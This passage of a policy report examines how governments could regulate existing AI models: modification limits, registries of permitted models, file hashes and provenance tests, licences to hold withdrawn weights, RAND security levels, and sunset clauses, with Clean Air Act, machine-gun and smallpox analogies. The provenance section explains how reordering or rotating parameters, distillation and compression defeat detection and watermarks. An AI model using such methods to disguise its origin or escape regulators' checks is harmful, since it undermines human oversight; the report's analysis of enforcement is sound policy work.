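The EPA also tried to define routine work with a percentage. Under a 2003 rule, an owner could replace equipment worth up to 20% of the value of a generating unit without losing the exemption, provided that the basic design stayed the same. Critics objected that a company could rebuild a whole unit in stages. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change". Lawmakers who set a percentage limit on changes to models would also face the critics' objection unless they counted successive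 changes together.

The studies of owners' behaviour have mixed results. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that the review requirement made owners in New York State modify existing plants less often. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) looked at coal plants after the government began to enforce the rules more strictly. It found that the plants with the most to lose cut their capital spending, but it found no clear effect on emissions or fuel efficiency. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2009) had a more favourable finding, that plants considerably more likely than average to be sued reduced their emissions by about 10% just before the 1999 lawsuits.

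So the rule did discourage large changes, especially once owners expected the government to enforce it, but this did not reliably reduce the harm. Some of the cancelled work might have made the plants cleaner. A limit on post-training could also discourage people from repairing a model's flaws, although most safety training is small enough to fit within any of the three limits.

Unlike the three compute limits, the Clean Air Act also defines a modification partly by its result. A comparable rule would end a model's exemption when a change raised its score on a dangerous-capability test by more than a set amount, however little compute the change took. That would cover a small but effective training run like s1's if it improved a dangerous ability, and it could cover scaffolding too. Regulators can monitor a power plant's chimneys continuously, but they would see only the model versions that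 people published or hosted, and would have to assume that private users had achieved scores at least as high.

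## How would a registry of permitted models work?

Under a registry of permitted models, any unlisted model is illegal. A government could instead list only the models it has withdrawn and leave all others legal. A permitted list bans harmless models that officials never examine, whereas a withdrawn list leaves dangerous models legal if officials never notice them. Identifying models is easier with a permitted list, because the holder of a permitted model wants officials to recognise it, while the holder of a withdrawn model has a reason to disguise it.

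### Existing and proposed lists

China has a working permitted list, but it covers services rather than models. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), interim rules on generative AI, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they allow a company to download an unlisted model and use it internally.

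Providers had filed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is nearly three times the June 2025 total of 439 given in MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). A simpler local register lists another 955 apps and functions, which only call models that others have filed. An app must display the name of the model it uses and the official number.

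The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains to applicants how to file a model. A company filing its own service submits a safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts with and without its added content filters. Provincial officials test the service and pass it to the national regulator for a second review. A company that fails can change the model and try again. An app that calls a filed model does not need the safety assessment.

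Software distributors can help enforce such a list. In July 2023, before the interim rules took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked permits under an earlier rule (lawyers 解 and 赵, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023).

In the United States, the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would have a federal council list excluded AI products from companies controlled by China and other countries that American law treats as adversaries. Federal agencies could not buy or use these products without an exemption, but private users could keep them. The bill sorts models by origin, so Qwen3-8B and Kimi K3 would presumably both be on the list, while a more dangerous American model would not.

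*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a permitted list for large models only. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and governments would make it "unlawful to deploy or use the services of an unregistered model". The paper suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then the strongest model. Microsoft's small Phi-4 scores five points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so a registry with that threshold would soon have had to cover many models that run on ordinary computers.

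### What an entry would hold

The table shows what an entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B might contain. The permitted uses are only an illustration.

| Field | Possible entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and applicant | OpenAI | Gives officials somebody to contact |
| Release date | August 2025 | Shows whether the model meets the cut-off date |
| Training compute | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) | Needed if the law uses a compute threshold |
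| Test results | 141 on Epoch AI's index, plus biology and hacking scores after fine-tuning | Justifies the decision and gives retests a baseline |
| File fingerprints | One code for each published file of weights | Lets holders check their copies |
| Parent model | None | Connects derivatives to their originals |
| Permitted uses | Running it, and modifying it up to the legal limit | Tells holders what they may do |

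A registry can easily record which model a derivative was made from when its developer cooperates. For example, Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model for the original's name, website and official filing number, and whether it is Chinese or foreign.

Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that would keep developers' reports confidential and would not collect the models themselves. A registry for a purge must instead publish the names and fingerprints of permitted models, because people need to read the list to comply with it. Officials should also keep a reference copy of every listed model to compare with suspected derivatives. This would reveal no trade secrets, because the weights are already public.

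### What a file fingerprint can identify

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A holder could therefore check a downloaded model against the registry without running it.

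Changing even one parameter produces a completely different hash, and fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly. Compression often stores each parameter in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which changes nearly the whole file. Saving identical parameters in another file format also changes the hash, though the model behaves the same.

A hash therefore works well for a permitted list, as long as people are content to use the exact files on it. Anyone can alter a banned file in seconds, so hashes work badly for a withdrawn list, although a hosting site could still use them to block uploads of unaltered copies.

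Hashes could be most useful in large data centres, where governments might require operators to run only listed files. Barnett cites research on verifying that chips run only approved models. One approach uses secure hardware that calculates a hash of the weights it loads and signs a record for inspectors. In another, inspectors rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the approved model and check that the answers match. Neither approach would help with a private server that nobody has declared. Gomes favours controls built into the hardware but acknowledges that it would be difficult to cover older chips and to use such controls at scale.

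### Testing whether one model descends from another

Officials need a provenance test, which estimates whether one model descends from another, to recognise altered copies. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the altered copy still resembles the original.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares models' weights directly. The tool reads samples from the same positions in each model, about 100 to 300 megabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known originals. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B would have had a completely different hash from the original, but their weights had a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that the samples point in the same direction. The copy's similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape was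 0.003.

In a test on published derivatives, the tool matched all 13 to the right parent and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, and a tool with a true false-match rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 107 independent comparisons. The tool also failed to recognise SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

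Officials cannot read the weights of a model that a company offers only through a server, but they can compare its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random pieces of text to two models and record the first token that each produces. Their measure is:

similarity = number of matching tokens ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also compare the suspect with a set of other models. They conclude that it descends from the candidate parent only if it matches that parent significantly more often than it matches any of the others. They tested the method on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derivatives really were. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, about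 one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

A search of a whole website would probably produce a lower share of correct accusations, because few of the models there descend from a withdrawn one. Suppose officials test 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are illegal derivatives. If the test finds 85% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 850 models correctly and 990 wrongly. Independent models can look related if their developers trained them on similar data or for the same specialised task. Officials should therefore examine a flagged model more closely before they order anyone to delete it.

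The evidence also has to be open to challenge. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one measure of their weights, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying Qwen, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculation. A company facing a deletion order would need access to the method and data, and somebody to hear its appeal.

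### Changes that hide a model's origin

Heavy modification makes it harder to detect which model another was derived from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that older methods that compare parameters gave clearly lower similarity scores for some extensively fine-tuned models, while scores from its own method stayed close to 1. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 derivatives of seven models and found that its fingerprint matched best after compression to fewer bits, and less well after distillation or pruning, which removes parts of a model.

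Distillation is a special problem because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the teacher. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) instead compared how models use tokens, and tried to find the originals of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The correct answer in each case was the model DeepSeek had started from, such as a version of Qwen, rather than R1. The method ranked the correct model first in one case and second in the other four. Compression also left little margin for error, since four-bit copies had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 to their originals, while the closest pair of different models scored 0.81.

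People can also deliberately disguise a model by reordering or rotating its parameters, so that it gives the same answers but looks different in a direct comparison. This defeats three of the four measures in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, and they do not claim that the fourth would stop a determined opponent. Nikolić and colleagues tested only people who were not trying to evade detection. Developers could embed a hidden mark, or watermark, in future models, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. Nobody can add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

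Provenance tests should therefore find most ordinary derivatives but miss many whose makers try to hide their origin. That is good enough for removing models from public websites, but not for finding the people who most want to keep a withdrawn model.

### Millions of models

The number of public models on Hugging Face nearly doubled to more than 2 million in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Bin Adil and Aamir put the total at 2.9 million in July 2026 and cite research finding that over 60% of the site's models have no listed parent model. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models.

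A regulator needs to compare each model only with the ones it has withdrawn. Comparing every model with every other would take far too long, and Casper and colleagues say that current methods cannot map the whole site. At two minutes per model, checking 2.9 million models against the withdrawn ones would take one machine 11 years, or a hundred machines about 40 days. One machine could check a day's new Qwen derivatives in about seven hours. The largest models would take longer, but computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than investigating the results and hearing appeals.

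The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a brief secondary summary, reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If so, officials could cover nearly all ordinary use by examining about 43,500 models. They might miss an obscure copy that only a few attackers want, so examining only the most downloaded models suits models that are dangerous only when many people use them.

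The same summary says that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. A government could keep these legal unless it withdrew a particular one, and require only larger models to be listed. Officials can read a model's parameter count from its files, but they would still need a separate rule for small specialist models, such as those that design molecules.

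### What happens to derivatives

The law needs a rule for derivatives. Without one, every fine-tuned copy of a permitted model would be illegal, and anyone could get around the withdrawal of a model by altering their copy. There are three main choices.

| Rule | Derivative of a permitted model | Derivative of a withdrawn model | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the parent's status | Legal | Illegal | A permitted model can become much stronger |
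| Register separately | Illegal until listed | Illegal until listed | Far too many applications |
| Inherit up to a modification limit | Legal up to the limit, then needs its own entry | Needs a separate rule | Files do not show how much training somebody added |

Registering each derivative separately would give the most accurate decisions, but Qwen's new derivatives alone would require about 70,000 applications a year. By comparison, China's register added 133 services in September and October 2026, a rate of about 800 a year.

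The best rule probably depends on whether the parent model is permitted or withdrawn. A derivative of a permitted model could inherit its legal status unless it exceeds the modification limit or tests show that it has become too capable. A derivative of a withdrawn model would be illegal however much anyone had changed it, so that people couldn't make a withdrawn model legal by training it further. The regulator could still approve a derivative separately, which would leave room for a small, harmless model made by cutting down a large one.

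Merged models can have both permitted and withdrawn parents. The safest rule is to ban any merged model with a withdrawn parent. Officials may be able to detect the mixture, since Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimated the shares of three parents in one merged model to within about 0.01 of the published recipe. But the tool needs a list of likely parents, and its estimates are misleading if the real parent is missing from the list.

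Under these rules, a model inherits its status from the model whose weights it was built on. If a government withdrew permission for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Qwen, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers would still be permitted. The regulator would have to test such a model directly.

### When the developer is gone or abroad

If only developers could apply for a listing, a company's bankruptcy could make its models illegal, and foreign developers could decide what local users were allowed to keep. The law should let others apply too, such as a hosting site, a business that uses the model or a group of researchers. The tests of GLM-5.2 showed that a government can assess an open-weight model without its developer's help. An outside applicant may not know how much compute was used to train the model, so the decision would have to rely on capability tests.

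China makes the service provider responsible for filing. Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company filed its own entry for a car assistant based on Skylark, a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). This gives officials a local company to deal with, but a model that people run at home may have no such provider.

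Paying for the tests is another problem. A study as thorough as OpenAI's could cost $1 million in computing, and each user would have a reason to wait for someone else to pay, because everybody could use the model once it was approved. A regulator could avoid this by testing the most popular models at public expense and letting people keep using them until it decides. Less popular models might still disappear because nobody thought them worth the cost of testing.

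### What happened when the machine-gun registry closed

The United States has run a closed list of legal machine guns for four decades. Federal law has required owners to register these weapons since 1934. In May 1986 Congress banned civilians from acquiring new ones but let them keep and sell those they already lawfully owned, with federal approval for each transfer. In 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which keeps the register, counted 175,977 that civilians could still trade. That number can only fall, as guns wear out or owners give them up.

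An M16 rifle that cost roughly $1,000 in the mid-1980s now sells for $30,000 or more, about a tenfold increase after inflation. The price keeps most people from buying one, so the closed registry limits ownership even though the old guns are still legal.

Closing a registry of AI models to new entries would limit the choice of models, but the number of people using them could keep growing. Each entry on a gun register is a single weapon with a serial number, while an entry for a model would cover any number of identical copies, and the millionth user could download one as easily as the first.

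The weeks before the gun registry closed are a more useful precedent. Manufacturers hurried to register as many weapons as they could between the House of Representatives' approval of the ban in April 1986 and the president's signature on 19 May. They also registered small conversion parts, some of which owners can still lawfully move from an old rifle to a new one. AI developers would have a similar reason to publish models before a registry closed. Lawmakers could prevent such a rush by setting the cut-off date no later than the day they announce the proposal.

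The closed list has also not stopped people from turning other guns into machine guns. The ATF recovered 5,454 illegal conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years. Some fit on the back of a pistol, and people can make them with a 3D printer. Permitted models would present the same problem, since anyone could modify a legal file at home.

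## Who could keep larger models under licence?

A government that withdraws models above a threshold could still license named organisations to keep them, subject to conditions. This would be safest if only a few organisations held the weights and everyone else with a good reason used the models on those organisations' servers. Licences cannot stop people from using copies they have kept privately, so the main argument for licensing is that lawful users would lose less.

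### Possible holders

| Applicant | Reason to keep a withdrawn model | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | To study how the model works inside and how training changes it | Often, though they could work on a host's machines |
| Security teams | To analyse attacks and test software | Sometimes, when data cannot leave the organisation |
| Hospitals | To process patient records | Rarely, if a trusted host may handle the records |
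| Archives | To preserve the model | Yes, but they need not run it |
| Government | To retest models and recognise derivatives | Yes |
| The original developer | To serve existing customers | Yes |

An applicant should first have to show that no permitted model would meet its needs. Many hospitals could probably summarise patient records with a smaller model, but a security team may need one as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2 because hosted models would not process real attack commands. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models.

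The case for licensing archives is simple, because they would store models without running them. Tests will misclassify some models near the threshold. If a government later admitted such a mistake, it could restore the model from an archive, whereas it could hardly ask people who had kept illegal copies to hand one over.

The original developer is the hardest case. It knows the model best and may have customers who depend on the model, but it is also the most able to make the model stronger, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro. The licence should therefore let the developer serve the model but not train it further. An American licence would not apply to the copies Moonshot keeps in China unless China had joined the ban.

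### What a licence could require

A licence to hold weights would name the machines that may store them and the people who may use those machines. The holder could encrypt the files and split the key between two people, so that neither could copy the weights without the other.

A licence could also limit how fast data leaves the building. A server that sends at most 10 kilobytes a second can still deliver about 2,500 tokens of text a second, but a thief would need more than three years to extract a one-terabyte model over the same connection. Compressing the weights first would shorten this time. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so inspectors would have to check the building as well as the network.

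Logs would record who used the model, for which project and what they asked it. Inspectors could compare a sample with the purposes named in the licence. A hospital's logs would contain patient details, so inspectors might have to read them on site. For a host with thousands of customers, a government might want permanent inspectors, which Barnett suggests for AI developers, following the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

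A fixed purpose is the hardest condition to check. An inspector can see that a researcher asked the model to write some code, but not whether the code will be used for a safety test or a better training method. The licence would also need a rule about outputs, because if a licensee published a million worked examples, other people could train their own models on them and reproduce some of the licensed model's ability, which is called distillation.

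Licence terms achieve little without inspection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. Meta could not know who held its models. A government licence would at least give the government a list of holders and the right to visit them.

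### Using a model without holding it

Structured access means giving a limited set of users controlled access to a model instead of releasing it widely. Users send requests to the licensee's server and get answers, but never receive the weights. The licensee can check identities, keep logs, close accounts and prevent users from removing the model's refusals.

A host could offer more than questions and answers. It could let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on its servers, or run a researcher's code on the model's internal calculations and return only the results. It could also let vetted security teams submit real attack commands. Some organisations would still object to sending their data to anyone else, and they would have the best claim to their own copy.

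In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of various controls. They see no technological obstacle to structured access, but they judge that securing weights still needs significant effort. Models that run only on particular hardware do not yet have working prototypes. These estimates are preliminary, but they support letting many people use the models through a few licensed holders.

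Unauthorised users can also gain access to hosted models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. An unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach it on launch day, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' security. A host that discovers unauthorised access can cut it off, but it cannot recall a model file that somebody has copied.

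### Security levels for weights

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts to develop it. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a holder should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the holder should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
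| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 requires interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND thinks this is practical because most uses do not require unrestricted access to the full weights. To guard against insiders, a holder would also have to keep the weights on few machines and give few people access to them.

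SL5 is far more demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first standard for it. One design for this level puts every system that touches the weights in an isolated enclave inside a single building, where the machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. Few universities or hospitals could afford such a facility.

The leading AI companies have not reached that level either. In May 2025, the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later put them broadly at SL3.

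RAND also says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. This weakens the case for imposing strict storage rules on licensees, since a thief could download the same model elsewhere. The rules make more sense once hosting sites have removed the model and a careless licensee might become the easiest source. SL3 seems about right for that situation. SL5 would add little, because a state agency that wanted the model would have downloaded it before the deadline.

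Stronger security is easier to justify for the derivatives that licensees make than for the published weights. A safety team may deliberately make a dangerous version of a model to test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No outsider has that version, so its theft would create a new danger. A licence could require only SL3 for the published weights but SL4 or SL5 for dangerous derivatives.

### The smallpox stocks

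Governments have run a similar scheme for more than forty years with the variola virus, which causes smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state centre at Koltsovo in Siberia, hold the known stocks. In 2011 the American collection had 450 isolates and the Russian one about 150 samples.

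WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the conditions. Scientists may work with the live virus only in the two centres' maximum-containment laboratories, and only with WHO's permission. An advisory committee assesses each project and considered ten in 2018. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce it from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. WHO teams are supposed to inspect each site every two years.

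WHO inspectors have not always managed regular visits. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023. In September 2019 a gas explosion there injured a worker but did not reach the stored virus. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026) but still admitted WHO inspectors to Atlanta that spring. WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing that needed immediate correction.

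WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, have repeatedly put off destroying the stocks.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Destroy all stocks except those at two centres |
| 1996 | Destroy the rest on 30 June 1999, after an earlier date in 1993 had passed |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for further research, with no new date |
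| 2007 | Hold a major review in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that the stocks should go, but set no date |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the matter by 2029 |

The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) called keeping the smallpox virus "temporary" and required the research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited". In 2011 the United States and Russia, which hold the virus, argued for keeping it, while other countries wanted it destroyed, in a discussion that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn called stormy.

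Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, argued for destroying the American and Russian smallpox stocks. He wrote that scientists had largely completed the approved research and that hostile states might use the stocks to justify weapons of their own. He added that if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate.

Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argued that destroying the stockpiles would give only an illusion of safety, because an escape from the two laboratories that held them was extremely unlikely and scientists could already recreate a similar virus. Weinstein added that destruction would permanently end research that might explain how the virus alters the human immune system.

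The reasons for keeping live variola virus have changed. In 2018 most of the advisory committee still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs but saw no need for it in vaccine work beyond the studies already approved, and members disagreed about diagnostic tests. By 2024 the committee unanimously favoured keeping the virus, partly because the research was helping against mpox, a related disease, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Governments first kept the stocks for a different reason, though this one may well be good. Holders of a withdrawn model would probably find new uses for it too, so the people who judge those uses should include some who do not hold it.

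### Why models are harder to lock up

The smallpox virus was much easier to collect than copies of an open-weight model would be. In 1981 only four countries were working with the virus or hosting a WHO centre, so WHO knew whom to ask, but nobody has a list of the people who downloaded Kimi K3. Growing the virus also takes a laboratory and skilled staff, whereas anyone can copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection.

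Witnesses can also confirm that a laboratory has destroyed a particular sample, as WHO staff did when South Africa destroyed its cloned fragments of the virus's DNA in January 2014. But watching someone delete a file doesn't show whether other copies exist.

Even so, the count missed some virus. In June 2014 staff at an American facility found 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked suspicious. Six contained live virus and had been there for decades, in one of the two countries authorised to keep it. The 2022 review *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes that forgotten vials and artificial synthesis make destroying the official stocks pointless. Forgotten copies of popular models must be far more common than forgotten vials.

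A leak of the virus, however, would be much worse than a leak of a model that is dangerous only when widely used. One escaped sample could start an epidemic, while one more copy of such a model would add very little harm. WHO's rules on named sites, approved projects and inspections are a useful pattern for licences, but most withdrawn models would not need security that strict.

### Would licences bind only the law-abiding?

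Opponents of restrictions argue, in Astral Codex Ten's words, that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Licences would partly address this objection by letting security teams keep the model too. But a criminal with a copy will not apply for a licence, so the logs and inspections would cover the people least likely to misuse the model.

The licence requirement would still be enforceable against companies that openly sell access to a model. A company that offers a withdrawn model to thousands of customers needs many chips and has to advertise. Cloud companies could ask to see its licence before renting it servers, and its customers could check a public list. These checks would make the model harder for casual users to find, though they would not stop a determined person from running it on a private server.

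### Large companies and closed models

Strict conditions favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. If meeting them cost $2 million a year, a host with a million customers would pay $2 per customer, while a hospital group with 2,000 users would pay $1,000 per user. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks worry safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

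Governments could reduce this advantage by licensing several competing hosts and requiring them to serve every qualified applicant on the same terms. A publicly funded host could serve universities and small hospitals. These measures would not fully replace open weights, because users would still depend on a supplier who could raise prices or refuse to serve them.

Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, scores higher than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index Raschka uses. If a government withdrew Kimi for being too capable but left Claude on sale, it would seem to be unfairly protecting Anthropic from a competitor. The best defence of treating them differently is that a company can cut off a user of a closed model, improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it altogether, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

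That defence depends on companies keeping their weights secure. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* found that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A stolen closed model could do more damage than another copy of Kimi, because it would be more capable and outsiders would not already have it.

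A government should therefore apply the same threshold to open and closed models. If closed models needed no licence, the accusation of favouritism would be justified. Anyone who held the weights of a model above the threshold would need a licence, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and unpublished models would need the higher security. Anthropic already accepts part of this, since Amodei wants the same mandatory tests for both kinds. Some unfairness would remain, because people who run Kimi at home would lose the freedom to run the model themselves, which Claude's customers never had.

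### Research during a ban

Supporters of an AI ban want time to solve alignment, and researchers will need capable models to study in the meantime. Small permitted models are enough for some of this work, but may not be enough for studying how stronger systems plan, deceive or resist correction, since some abilities appear only in larger models. If every strong open model disappeared, outside researchers could study the strongest remaining models only as far as the companies allowed. Licences to keep larger open models would let universities and independent institutes check the companies' claims.

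But the same research could also show people how to build more capable AI. Secure storage does not prevent this, because researchers take what they learn with them when they leave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pick up some technical know-how from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Barnett would aim research restrictions narrowly at work that increases general AI capabilities, which would leave most safety research lawful. A committee could approve each project, as WHO's does, and check whether a weaker model would be enough. A team studying why refusals fail could probably start with a permitted model and apply for a larger one if the results seemed to depend on size. A proposal to train a withdrawn model to do AI research would need much stronger reasons, even if the aim was to measure the danger.

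## Should exemptions expire?

Licences and exemptions for existing models could last indefinitely or end on a set date. An end date makes most sense for licences to hold withdrawn models and for permitted models close to the threshold, where later improvements could matter. Small, harmless models should stay legal unless officials decide otherwise. Some proposals would instead lower the threshold every year, which suits new training but not existing models.

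### Three ways to end an exemption

Suppose a law lets people keep any model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A sunset clause set for 1 January 2030 would make every exempt model illegal on that day unless lawmakers renewed the exemption.

If the threshold were scheduled to fall by two-thirds each year, it would drop below Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP after about 13 months, even if nobody had improved the model.

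A review clause would only require officials to reconsider the rule by a certain date. Kimi K2 would stay legal unless they changed the rule.

The choice matters most when a government misses the deadline or cannot agree, and so does nothing. People would then lose the exemption under a sunset clause, lose it for the largest models first under a falling threshold, and keep it under a review clause.

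### How fast would a threshold have to fall?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* a year, a limit that holds capability constant must fall at the same rate:

limit after *t* years = starting limit ÷ *r*^*t*

A drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is a factor of 100, so the time it takes is:

*t* = log(100) ÷ log(*r*)

That is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 1.1 years if *r* is 60, the lowest and highest estimates Barnett reports.

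| Years after the start | Limit if *r* is 3 (FLOP) | Limit if *r* is 60 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

Once the limit fell below 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for forbidden runs among computations that people don't have to report under MIRI's draft.

Scher and colleagues say that the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would shrink too, at the same rate as the compute requirement. At the slower rate, a limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. On that estimate, the limit would fall to a single home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor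 home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well as training.

If those restrictions worked, progress would slow, and a schedule based on the old rate would lower the limit faster than necessary. The schedule could also be too slow if a breakthrough sped progress up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. A falling threshold therefore needs regular reviews to correct it.

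MIRI's draft does not schedule reductions in the compute limit. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. In that time the compute requirement would fall 27-fold at the slower rate and 216,000-fold at the faster one, so the conferences alone could not keep the limit up to date. Scher and colleagues chose three years, rather than the five used for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may need to be even shorter.

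The Technical Body could act between conferences, but its emergency changes last only thirty days unless both the United States and China approve them, so either country could restore the old limit by doing nothing. With scheduled reductions, the limit would instead keep dropping unless both countries agreed to stop it. That would be safer but harder to negotiate, since each government would have to accept future cuts before it knew whether they were necessary.

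None of this is a good reason to lower the threshold for existing models. Better training methods help people train new models, but they don't change the weights of finished ones. If the limit for keeping old models started at 10^25 FLOP and fell to a third of its value each year, Kimi K2.5 would become illegal after about six months and Llama 3.1 8B after 23 months, whether or not either had become more dangerous. Old models can improve through post-training and better scaffolding, but a regulator can measure those gains by retesting the models. The falling limit should apply to new training and, if necessary, to further training of old models.

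### Transition dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives existing products extra time to comply in several ways. The table summarises the main rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. "High-risk" systems include some recruitment tools and some components of medical devices.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | When the exemption ends |
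|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output as artificial) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

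The first row covers many of the open-weight models that a purge would affect. If Moonshot put Kimi K2 on the European market on its release in July 2025, the company has until August 2027 to meet any duties the Act places on it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B a few days after the cut-off date and gets no extra time.

When this exemption ends, the duties will fall on the developer, so a user's copy of Kimi K2 will not become illegal if Moonshot misses the deadline. A law that made models illegal on a set date would also need rules for what hosts and users must do with their copies.

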